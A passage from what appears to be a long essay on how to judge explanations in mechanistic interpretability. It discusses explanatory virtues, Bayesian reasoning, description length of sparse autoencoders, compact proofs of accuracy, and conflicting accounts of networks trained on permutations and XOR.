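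The complete record of a network's arithmetic is true by construction, and they find it accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable. But they say it isn't simple, fruitful or hard to vary, which are the three virtues they consider most important for a good explanation.

This doesn't refute the framework, because a true explanation can lack a sign of truth. But people reject the complete record because they can't use it, not because they doubt it. This suggests that simple explanations appeal to people at least partly because they are easier to use, and that part of their appeal is not evidence about the model.

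Ayonrinde and Jaburi may give a better reason to expect simple explanations of neural networks to be true. They argue that networks develop internal structures that compress information about the world as they learn to generalise. If so, a compact explanation can match a compact structure in the network. But networks also memorise, and a simple explanation of how a network reproduces a memorised quotation would be wrong because of its simplicity.

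The "no miracles" argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to defend realism, can't settle the question either. According to this argument, we should infer that a theory is true because its truth would best explain its success. Lipton points out that this is itself an inference to the best explanation. Someone who doubts that form of reasoning therefore has no reason to accept the argument.

An experiment would give more convincing evidence of which virtues are signs of truth. Researchers have built test beds of small networks whose algorithms they already know. They could collect many explanations of these networks, score each one for every virtue without consulting the known algorithm, and then check which scores predict whether an explanation is true. The results might not carry over to large models that learned their own algorithms.

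### Can a bolder claim be more probable?

Precision seems an odd sign of truth, because a precise claim can't be more probable than a vaguer claim it entails. For example, "the model used a feature for Texas" can't be more probable than "the model used a feature for some state". McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, trace this observation to Popper and examine how van Fraassen used it. Van Fraassen separated virtues that give us more reason to believe a theory from virtues that make it more informative, and argued that being informative is no reason for belief.

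McCain and Poston reply that this argument would also rule out ordinary inferences. Adding any uncertain belief to the ones you already have makes the whole set less likely to be entirely true. If that were a reason not to add it, you couldn't even conclude that your roommate ate the missing pizza.

They also show how a good explanation can gain probability. Suppose there are only two possible explanations of two facts. The first starts with a probability of 0.3 and gives each fact a probability of 0.9. The second starts at 0.7 and gives each fact a probability of only 0.3. If the facts are independent given either explanation, the probability of the first one rises to

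$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

The explanation that made the bolder correct predictions has overtaken its rival, which is possible because the two exclude each other. The Texas claim can't overtake the state claim, because whenever the Texas claim is true, the state claim is too. Suppose the Texas claim starts with a probability of 0.2, other ways of using a state feature with 0.4, and memorisation with 0.4. An experiment then gives a result with probability 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 under these three explanations. The Texas claim rises from 0.2 to 0.53, while the claim that the model used some state feature rises from 0.6 to 0.88. The precise claim gained proportionally more, but it is still less probable than the vague one.

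An explanation's precision is a sign that it is true only when its predictions have come true and the competing explanations are plausible. Before the predictions are tested, precision is a reason to test them.

McCain and Poston add that an explanation can strengthen our reasons for a belief without making it more probable. If good statistics have already convinced us that smoking causes cancer, learning how it does so may hardly change our confidence, but it would give us reason to keep the belief even if we discovered that someone had fabricated some of the data. Similarly, if a medical model has passed thousands of tests, an account of how it reads scans may add little to our confidence in it, but could still give us reason to trust the model if someone found a flaw in the tests.

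### The best of a bad lot

The figure of 0.79 depends on the assumption that there are only two possible explanations. Van Fraassen's best-known objection to inference to the best explanation is that we can rarely assume this. We can only choose among the explanations somebody has thought of, so the winner may be what he calls "the best of a bad lot". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the inference is reliable only if the best of all possible explanations is usually among those we have considered. That would take a special talent for thinking of the right explanation, and we have little reason to think we have one. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the problem would remain even if the best explanation of the evidence were generally true.

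For example, suppose nobody had considered a third explanation that deserved a starting probability of 0.3 and predicts both facts with certainty. Including it reduces the starting probabilities of the other two to 0.21 and 0.49.

| Explanation | Final probability if only two exist | Final probability with the third |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Third | – | 0.58 |

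The first explanation is now probably false, but it is still almost four times as probable as the second. So an unknown rival can greatly lower our confidence in an explanation without changing how it compares with the ones we know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which of two competing explanations we should prefer. The bad-lot objection doesn't affect that question, but it does matter when someone goes on to believe the preferred explanation.

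Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* divides replies to the objection into those that revise the rule of inference and those that reject the objection as mistaken. Lipton's version of the rule allows us to infer the best available explanation only if it is good enough. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) requires us to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before we can infer the best one. He acknowledges that this means the inference comes relatively late in an inquiry.

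Much of interpretability probably hasn't reached that stage. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* draws on Kuhn's argument that, without a shared paradigm, reasonable researchers can reach incompatible conclusions from the same data. In the case of the clock-arithmetic networks, the set of candidate explanations was too small. Comparing the original account, in which the networks add angles, with every other explanation known at the time would not have revealed the Pizza procedure.

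### The same criteria with different weights

Kuhn argued that scientists can share all five of his criteria and still choose different theories, because they interpret or weigh the criteria differently.

His example was the dispute between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same case to illustrate simplicity, but they credit Copernicus with elliptical orbits, which Kepler discovered. Copernicus used circles on circles, as Ptolemy had. Which theory was simpler depended on what people wanted to do with it. An astronomer calculating the position of Mars would have found the two about equally laborious, while someone who only wanted to know roughly why planets sometimes appear to move backwards would have found Copernicus's simpler.

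Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different uses for an explanation can value different virtues most. An engineer with a deadline may care most about simplicity, and an auditor about accuracy. This seems to make judgements of truth depend on goals again.

Those preferences can guide which explanation to use, but not which one to believe. Bayes' theorem always gives one bit of accuracy the same weight as one bit of prior probability, and it has no term for a deadline. So if simplicity is evidence that an explanation is true, it is equally strong evidence whether the engineer or the auditor is judging.

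Two people judging whether an explanation is true can still disagree about priors. One may expect networks to contain tidy algorithms, while the other expects a mass of overlapping shortcuts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes explanatory virtues as prior probabilities over explanations or as limits on which ones to consider. Judgements of truth therefore depend on theoretical assumptions but not on values, and evidence about many networks could eventually resolve the disagreement.

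### When practical success is evidence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on a practical task as a kind of fruitfulness, which is supposed to be a sign of truth. For example, researchers have used sparse autoencoder features to make models forget information and to build more robust classifiers. But the random heatmaps also succeeded at a practical task, so an explanation can succeed this way without being true.

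Success is good evidence for an explanation only if a false explanation would probably have failed. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being true, and would have a 90% chance of succeeding if it were. If it would also have an 80% chance of succeeding when false, success raises the probability that it is true only to 53%. If it would have only a 10% chance of succeeding when false, success raises that probability to 90%. The hotel-review task was like the first case, because a false explanation would probably have succeeded too.

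Lipton's main historical example is of the second kind. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis investigated why women in one maternity ward of his hospital were dying of childbed fever far more often than women in the other. Neither overcrowding nor diet differed between the wards in a way that could explain this, but medical students came to the first ward straight from autopsies. Semmelweis made them disinfect their hands, and the fever declined. This practical success would have been surprising if diet had been the cause. It was much weaker evidence about what the students had carried on their hands, since disinfection might have removed many things. Replacing Texas with California was a similar test of the Dallas circuit.

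Running an interpretability method on a network that has learned nothing is an unusually direct way to find out whether a false explanation would also have succeeded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They hadn't corrected for having looked in so many places. The paper repeats the demonstration with a language model whose weights were random. A simple classifier given the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict to some extent whether each review was positive.

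The activations of a random network carry information about the input words. A classifier's success at predicting sentiment from a trained model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about sentiment, unless the classifier does clearly worse on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the same warning about tests of usefulness, which can also mislead if they have no such baseline and no estimate of uncertainty.

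### Three standards for testing

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter checklist, in which a claim about a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Reproducible claims hold up across repeated runs and small changes. In one case they cite, researchers who trained an autoencoder on chats found a feature for refusing requests, but the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. Predictive claims describe what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried.

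In their example, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender and chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron behind this choice. In the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Both readings fit all the training data, so repeating the analysis on that data can't distinguish them. A case with a female doctor could, because the neuron should be active if it represents "doctor" and inactive if it represents "male".

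For this reason, Lee and colleagues call falsifiability and reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient". They rate four kinds of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which answer by way of concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, which shows where the model draws information from | No | No | No |
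| Probing, which trains a classifier to read a concept from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are also judgements, and they don't fully agree with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who say with little reservation that falsifiability is valued in work on sparse autoencoders. The difference may be that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a method's aims, while Lee and colleagues consider what its claims achieve. The "yes" for probing also needs qualifying, because a probe that reliably finds sentiment even in a random network is still perfectly reproducible.

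Both lists include falsifiability, and being predictive is close to being fruitful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric covers part of reproducibility under consistency, which includes whether repeated runs of a method agree. But Lee and colleagues leave out simplicity, unification and laws. Their standards are easier to defend as signs of truth because they all concern how an explanation fares when someone tests it. However, they can't decide between two accounts of a neuron that agree about every sentence anyone could try. Both accounts would meet all three standards equally well, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi would still prefer the simpler one.

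## How should accuracy be weighed against simplicity?

If two explanations are equally accurate, there is little to lose by choosing the simpler one. The choice is harder when the simpler one is less accurate, as it usually is with large networks.

The hospital's three explanations used 5, 50 and 5,000 features, and matched its model in 80%, 95% and 99.9% of cases. A fourth explanation with 60 features and a 90% match wouldn't be worth using, because the 50-feature one is both shorter and more accurate. The original three are all worth considering because they lie on a frontier, meaning nobody can make any of them simpler without losing accuracy.

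Once we have decided how to measure accuracy and simplicity, the model determines how accurate an explanation can be at each level of simplicity. How much accuracy to give up for simplicity still depends on what the reader is going to do.

The minimum description length principle, which comes from statistics, seems to avoid this choice by measuring both quantities in bits:

$$L(\text{data}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{explanation})$$

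The last term is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly from the explanation. The best explanation has the smallest total. This works well for noisy data, because fitting the noise lengthens the explanation by more than it shortens the corrections. But Gauderis and colleagues point out that a network isn't noisy data, since researchers already have its exact weights. They therefore let the user set a minimum level of faithfulness, then look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. This seems right, because minimising the total suits someone who wants to reconstruct the model exactly, which is rarely why people want an explanation.

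### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. Conciseness is the explanation's description length, the number of bits it takes up in a fixed code. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation.

Measures of simplicity can differ widely for the same object. The first million digits of pi count as a million entities. A code that gives every digit the same number of bits needs about 3.3 million bits to store them, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them all.

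Each measure also depends on a choice that the model doesn't make for us:

- The number of entities depends on the units. A circuit might be one circuit, twenty features or thousands of neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that counting treats a very complicated entity and a very simple one as equals.
- Description length depends on the code. In Morse code, "tee" is much shorter than "joy", although both words have three letters.
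- The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for pi needs a shorter program to print its digits.

A theorem limits how much the choice of language can change the length of the shortest program for an object. Between any two general-purpose languages, the difference is at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. This hardly matters for an enormous object, but a translator may take thousands of bits, which could easily exceed the difference in length between two short explanations. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so researchers mostly count entities or bits.

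### Fewer features, more bits

Suppose two sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations equally well. One has a dictionary of 1,000 features, with 10 active at a time. The other has 100,000 features, with 8 active. Each active feature has a strength, which takes 8 bits to write down. We also have to say which features are active. If $k$ of $D$ features are active, there are $\binom{D}{k}$ possible sets, so the length is

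$$L = 8k + \log_2 \binom{D}{k}$$

| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Active features | 10 | 8 |
| Bits for their strengths | 80 | 64 |
| Bits to identify them | 78 | 118 |
| Total bits | 158 | 182 |

The large dictionary gives the simpler explanation if we count active features, and the small one does if we count bits. Picking out 8 features from 100,000 takes more information than picking out 10 from 1,000. (If we counted every feature in the dictionary as an entity, the small dictionary would win on parsimony too.)

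The result depends on the code. If we identify the features one at a time, in order, the total becomes 180 bits for the small dictionary and 197 for the large one, so the small dictionary still has the lower total. But if each strength takes 32 bits, a common format for numbers in computing, the totals become 398 and 374 bits, and the large dictionary has the lower total.

These figures don't include the bits needed to store the dictionary. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, each feature would be a list of 768 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the small dictionary takes about 6 million bits and the large one about 614 million. Either dictionary adds less than one bit per word when spread over a billion words of text. Over a million words, the small one adds 6 bits per word and the large one adds 614, which would outweigh everything else in the table.

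### Autoencoders as compression

This way of comparing autoencoders comes from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts: the active features with their strengths, and a decoder that turns these back into approximate activations. The description length is the total for both parts. But the friend needs the decoder only once, so its share becomes negligible when there is enough data. With $B$ bits for each strength, and features identified one at a time, the first part takes at most about

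$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features, about 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits for each word or word fragment. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the autoencoder, which captured only 93% of the variation in the activations.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 words or fragments. Only one feature would ever be active, so nothing could beat it on the number of active features, but it would explain nothing. The formula gives it about 2,006 bits, more than the ordinary autoencoder. (The paper prints a different figure, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

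Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes but the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active features produced features that were small fragments of digits. Very large dictionaries with few active features produced features that were almost whole digits, close to memorised examples. The shortest descriptions came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

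That result is encouraging because a person might describe a digit by its strokes. But it comes from one simple set of images, and the researchers judged the features by looking at them.

They also used description length to study feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are legal. An autoencoder could have one feature for each property and activate both for a French legal text. Or it could have three features that never activate together: French but not legal, legal but not French, and both. The table applies their formulas to this example, with each feature either on or off.

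| Texts that are both French and legal | Active features, two-feature version | Active features, three-feature version | Bits, two-feature version | Bits, three-feature version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (closely related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so training an autoencoder to minimise this number rewards splitting whether or not the combination is interesting, whereas minimising description length rewards splitting only when the two properties occur together often enough.

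Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that switching to description length solved three problems with autoencoders: unwanted splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation. "Solved" is too strong for the first two, because the evidence on splitting is a calculation with two hypothetical features and the evidence on dictionary size comes from handwritten digits.

Even in theory, a short description can be as unreadable as a zip file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition, "independent additivity", which requires that a person can understand each feature separately and then combine what they have learned. This condition accounts for much of the explanation's readability, and description length is used only to choose among the explanations that satisfy it.

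### From an explanation to a guarantee

A short description of activations may still leave out how a model uses them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured simplicity by the work needed to prove something about the model's behaviour. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs. The method has four steps:

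1. Researchers explain the model. These models pay more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number that gets the most attention. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.
2. They write a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and uses the explanation to calculate a bound on the model's accuracy.
3. They prove that, whatever the weights, the verifier's answer is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The answer is therefore a guaranteed lower bound.
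4. They run the verifier and count its arithmetic operations. This is the cost of the proof.

A bad explanation can only produce a guarantee that is true but weak, such as "this model is right at least 3% of the time".

The simplest verifier uses no explanation of the model. It runs the model on all 17 million possible inputs and counts the correct answers. In his interview with Filan, Gross says this takes about a minute for inputs of four numbers, but for twenty numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Stopping halfway would give a guarantee of about 50%. To show understanding, a proof has to guarantee higher accuracy than this method does with the same amount of computation.

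One way to shorten a proof is to avoid checking complicated inputs. Take the input 12, 7, 40, 23. Gross and colleagues showed, roughly, that the model must get this input right if it gets the simpler inputs right that end in 23, have 40 as their largest number, and use at most one of 12 and 7. There are far fewer of these to check. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, and assume the worst case for everything else.

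Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results for four of them. "Unexplained dimensions" are the values that someone who accepts the explanation would still have to look up in the model.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
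| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without one trick for combining errors | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The second proof is less than 5 percentage points weaker than the first and takes about four million times less compute. The last proof takes at least as much compute as the third and is much weaker, so it isn't on the frontier.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that short proofs require understanding. Part of this link may be built in, since a proof that has to look up fewer values will tend to need fewer operations.

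Their other result, which is more informative, concerns proofs that treat the attention calculation as if it depended only on the size of each number. This assumption is nearly true of all the models, but where it was closer to true, the same kind of proof gave a tighter bound with the same amount of computation. In the clearest case, how close the assumption was to true explained about 41% of the variation between bounds.

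However, this method doesn't reward explaining a model's mistakes, because it proves a lower bound on accuracy, and that bound still holds if the verifier counts any difficult input as wrong. An engineer looking for the cause of an error would need to prove something other than this bound, which Gross says the framework allows.

### Why long proofs are hard to shorten

The obstacle to scaling is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A network's weights contain many small values that serve no obvious purpose and mostly cancel out. We can see that they cancel by running the model, but a short proof can't include a run on every input. Unless we can explain the cancellation, the proof has to assume that all the small errors push in the same harmful direction and grow from one step to the next.

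Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) show how quickly a bound can loosen when it is calculated with less computation. The example is a quantity that comes from multiplying several matrices together, and its true value is about 1.8. Doing only part of the multiplication gives an upper bound of about 5.7, and the method that needs the least computation gives one of about 97. With errors that large, a proof cannot give a useful guarantee about accuracy.

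Progress since then has mostly been on parts of models. Previously, a person had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single set of features. The proof treats each feature separately, then adds an allowance for how features affect one another. In a small model that writes children's stories, these allowances are still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the bounds give some information about individual layers of one type.

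The researchers also trained crosscoders to keep the allowances small. The strongest feature normally accounted for about 30% of the total input to a neuron. This training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, one crosscoder trained this way retained 63% of the performance it had recovered with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

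In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculate a guaranteed limit on how far a GPT-2 autoencoder can be from the model when someone rewords a sentence. They then retrained the autoencoder for one layer, taking this limit into account. This lowered the limit by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to about 14. The original autoencoder was therefore far from the best possible combination of accuracy and simplicity on these two measures. Researchers who think they have to trade one for the other may be able to improve both by training their tool better.

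Ladner and Althoff call the retrained autoencoder more interpretable because fewer features are active, but that measure was misleading in the example with two dictionaries. They also could guarantee survival under rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features, perhaps because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Their verifiers can't yet handle the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which finds circuits with provable guarantees, reports the same limitation.

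Another option is to give up on certainty. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, in which small errors mostly cancel. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that does this for networks with random weights and needs less computation than running them on random inputs. It names trained networks, which are the ones people want explained, as a key remaining challenge.

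### When does compression help people?

Gauderis and colleagues try to say when a shorter description of a model is also easier for people to understand. They divide an explanation's complexity in two. Representation complexity, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they connect, which can be calculated from the model. Interpretation complexity, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the effort needed to relate those parts to ideas the interpreter already has, so it depends on the person.

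One worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each component or connection takes 16.

| Description of the classifier | Connections and components | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block that does everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share information | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
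| Separate parts that share nothing | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Splitting the block makes the diagram more complicated, but it saves more bits on the weights than it adds to the diagram. Removing the shared connection then saves another 80 bits and lets someone study the colour part without thinking about animals.

Compression doesn't always help like this. It might replace familiar parts with a few very efficient ones that nobody can make sense of. Gauderis and colleagues therefore accept a compressed version only if

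$$\text{decrease in } L^{\text{rep}} \;\ge\; \text{increase in } L^{\text{int}}$$

In the example, removing the shared connection would still be worthwhile if the new parts took up to 80 more bits to interpret.

Nobody knows how to measure those 80 bits. Gauderis and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. With such a code, shortening the description can never make the model harder to interpret, so every compression passes the test. The reasoning is correct, but someone still has to find a code that meets this condition, and it may not be the same for a doctor as for an engineer. The code in Gauderis and colleagues' own example doesn't meet it.

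They hope such codes exist because of a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the "weak principle of explanatory optimism". The conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, which would make sense if models and people used the same regularities to solve a task. The formal results don't depend on it, but if it is false for some model, a short and faithful description of that model might be useless to us. An experiment could test this by giving people several equally faithful descriptions and checking whether they learn more from the shorter ones.

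### Is a shorter explanation more likely to be true?

Along the frontier, shorter explanations are less accurate and in that sense further from the truth. Gross and colleagues found this with their proofs, which they shortened partly by ignoring things the models do.

When two explanations are equally accurate, treating the shorter one as more probable requires a prior that favours short descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the code used to write it. If each extra bit halved an explanation's probability, the small dictionary, whose description is 24 bits shorter, would be more than ten million times as probable as the large one. Writing the strengths with 32 bits instead of 8 would reverse this and make the large dictionary more than ten million times as probable, even though changing a number format can't be evidence about what a model has learned.

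Ayonrinde and colleagues partly answer this by using as few bits as they can while keeping the error within a set tolerance, rather than choosing an arbitrary number. But the user sets the tolerance, so the ranking could still change with the user's goals, which aren't evidence either.

The shortness of an explanation would be evidence that it is true if training tended to produce networks that can be described briefly in the particular code someone is using. That may be the case for some codes and some networks, but researchers would have to test it. Until they do, an explanation's length is a better guide to how easy it is to store, check or read than to whether it is true.

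In the models that find the largest number in a list, attention depends on each number's size and, slightly, on its position. When Gross and colleagues removed the dependence on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so an explanation that leaves it out is shorter and predicts the models' accuracy just as well. But the real models do depend on position, and someone trying to work out why one of them fails on a particular list might need to know that.

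## What if rival explanations pass the same tests?

Two teams ran careful experiments on the same kind of small network and reached conclusions that could not both be right. The networks had learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication.

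Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. Given a pair, $a$ and $b$, the network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as $b$ followed by $a$. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same task, training the network on 40% of the pairs and testing it on the other 8,640. Memorising the training pairs doesn't help with these, so a network that gets them right must have learned something general.

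### Multiplying matrices or ruling out moves

On Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network looks up a matrix (a grid of numbers) for each permutation. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where "tr" adds up the numbers on the diagonal. For the matrices that did most of the work in their main network, the score has a simple meaning. Do $b$, then $a$, then undo $c$, and count the objects that end up where they started. The score is that count minus one. The right answer puts all five objects back and scores 4, while a wrong answer leaves at least two out of place and scores at most 2. The network that adds angles on a dial is a special case, in which each matrix describes a rotation.

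On Stander and colleagues' account, the network rules answers out. Each neuron checks for one move, such as whether the combined permutation takes the object in place 5 to place 1. This happens only if $b$ moves that object to some place and $a$ moves the object in that same place to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers, one for each permutation:

| Place in between | If $b$ moves the object from place 5 to here | If $a$ moves the object here to place 1 |
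|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If $b$ moves the object to place 2 and $a$ moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If $b$ moves it to place 4 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron is then active, and the network can rule out every answer that takes the object from place 5 to place 1. Neurons of this type output zero when the sum is negative, so other neurons with the signs reversed have to catch those cases. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and together they identify the permutation. (Mathematicians call the set of permutations that share such a move a coset.)

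Both teams had good evidence. The matrix formula accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores of Chughtai and colleagues' main network. When they removed the main matrix product from its activations, the network did worse than random guessing. In 128 networks, Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them. Their account also implies that it only matters whether a sum is zero, so a network should still work if its neurons treat −4 like 4. When they made this change, average accuracy was 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

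Much of the evidence for the matrix explanation didn't count against the coset explanation. The matrix score depends on how many objects the correct answer and $c$ send to the same place. A network that checks moves one at a time would produce similar scores, because it in effect counts the moves the two permutations share. Stander and colleagues proved that the two explanations should give correlated scores.

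### What both teams had missed

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reexamined the networks and found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network carries out the multiplication step. Stander and colleagues had not explained why a network uses some numbers that cancel rather than others.

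The missing structure was a set of points. For the most common matrices, the set consists of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, which the matrices rearrange just as the permutations rearrange the five objects. Each neuron's input weights come from the points' positions along one direction. Such weights fit both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, and Wu and colleagues proved that no other weights do. So the two teams had inferred incompatible algorithms from compatible observations.

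The new account also explained why networks learned one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common type and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues then used the explanations to prove guarantees of accuracy for 100 networks. The coset account yielded no guarantee for any of them. The new account yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and none for about half. In many of the failures, the researchers could see that the network didn't work as their account described. As they acknowledge, a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have underestimated the network's accuracy.

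Their most worrying result came from repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so these interventions would not have exposed the coset account as false, though they might have exposed some other false explanations.

### 45,702 explanations of one network

The two teams' dispute led to a better explanation, at least for half the networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether we can expect only one explanation to pass the usual tests. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests.

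They trained a tiny network on XOR, a task with two inputs in which the answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. Several algorithms can solve even this simple task. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either is true.

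Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions:

- **From network to algorithm.** They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these they listed the ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 labellings each.
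- **From algorithm to network.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from one input into a run on another and checked that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Together, the searches found 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Within each search, the explanations concern the same behaviour of the same network, take the same form and pass the same test, so differences between interpreters don't account for their number. Nobody can choose between them by stating a goal, because the goal was the same throughout.

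Bigger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from network to algorithm, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithm to network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

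The count overstates the conflict. Running a circuit in isolation tests only its output, so a spare circuit could pass even if the full network hardly relied on it. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons as incompatible. But a network might carry out a step twice, and then both explanations would be partly right. Two different algorithms passed a test that involved changing the running network, however, and that result is harder to dismiss.

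### Is there still one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model's ur-explanation is unique. They base this on their "no miracles" argument, but they include uniqueness in its conclusions without a separate step to support it. A network's success may show that it contains structure, but not that the structure has only one ideal explanation.

Thousands of incompatible explanations of the XOR network pass the same tests. That counts against the argument that a false explanation could predict a network's activations and survive interventions only by a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly reply that they require an explanation to match the activations at every layer, whereas a logic gate only specifies which of two ranges an activation falls in. A closer match would probably rule out many candidates, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

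Méloux and colleagues' results weaken our reasons for thinking that a successful explanation is the true one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that someone who believes in one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. But Méloux and colleagues' results don't prove that there are many true explanations, since several explanations can pass the same tests when only one is true.

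The same paper gives an example in which better evidence does so. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. There are three candidate circuits:

| Circuit | Right output when the rest is switched off? | Right output after we set A to 1? | Right output after we set B to 1? |
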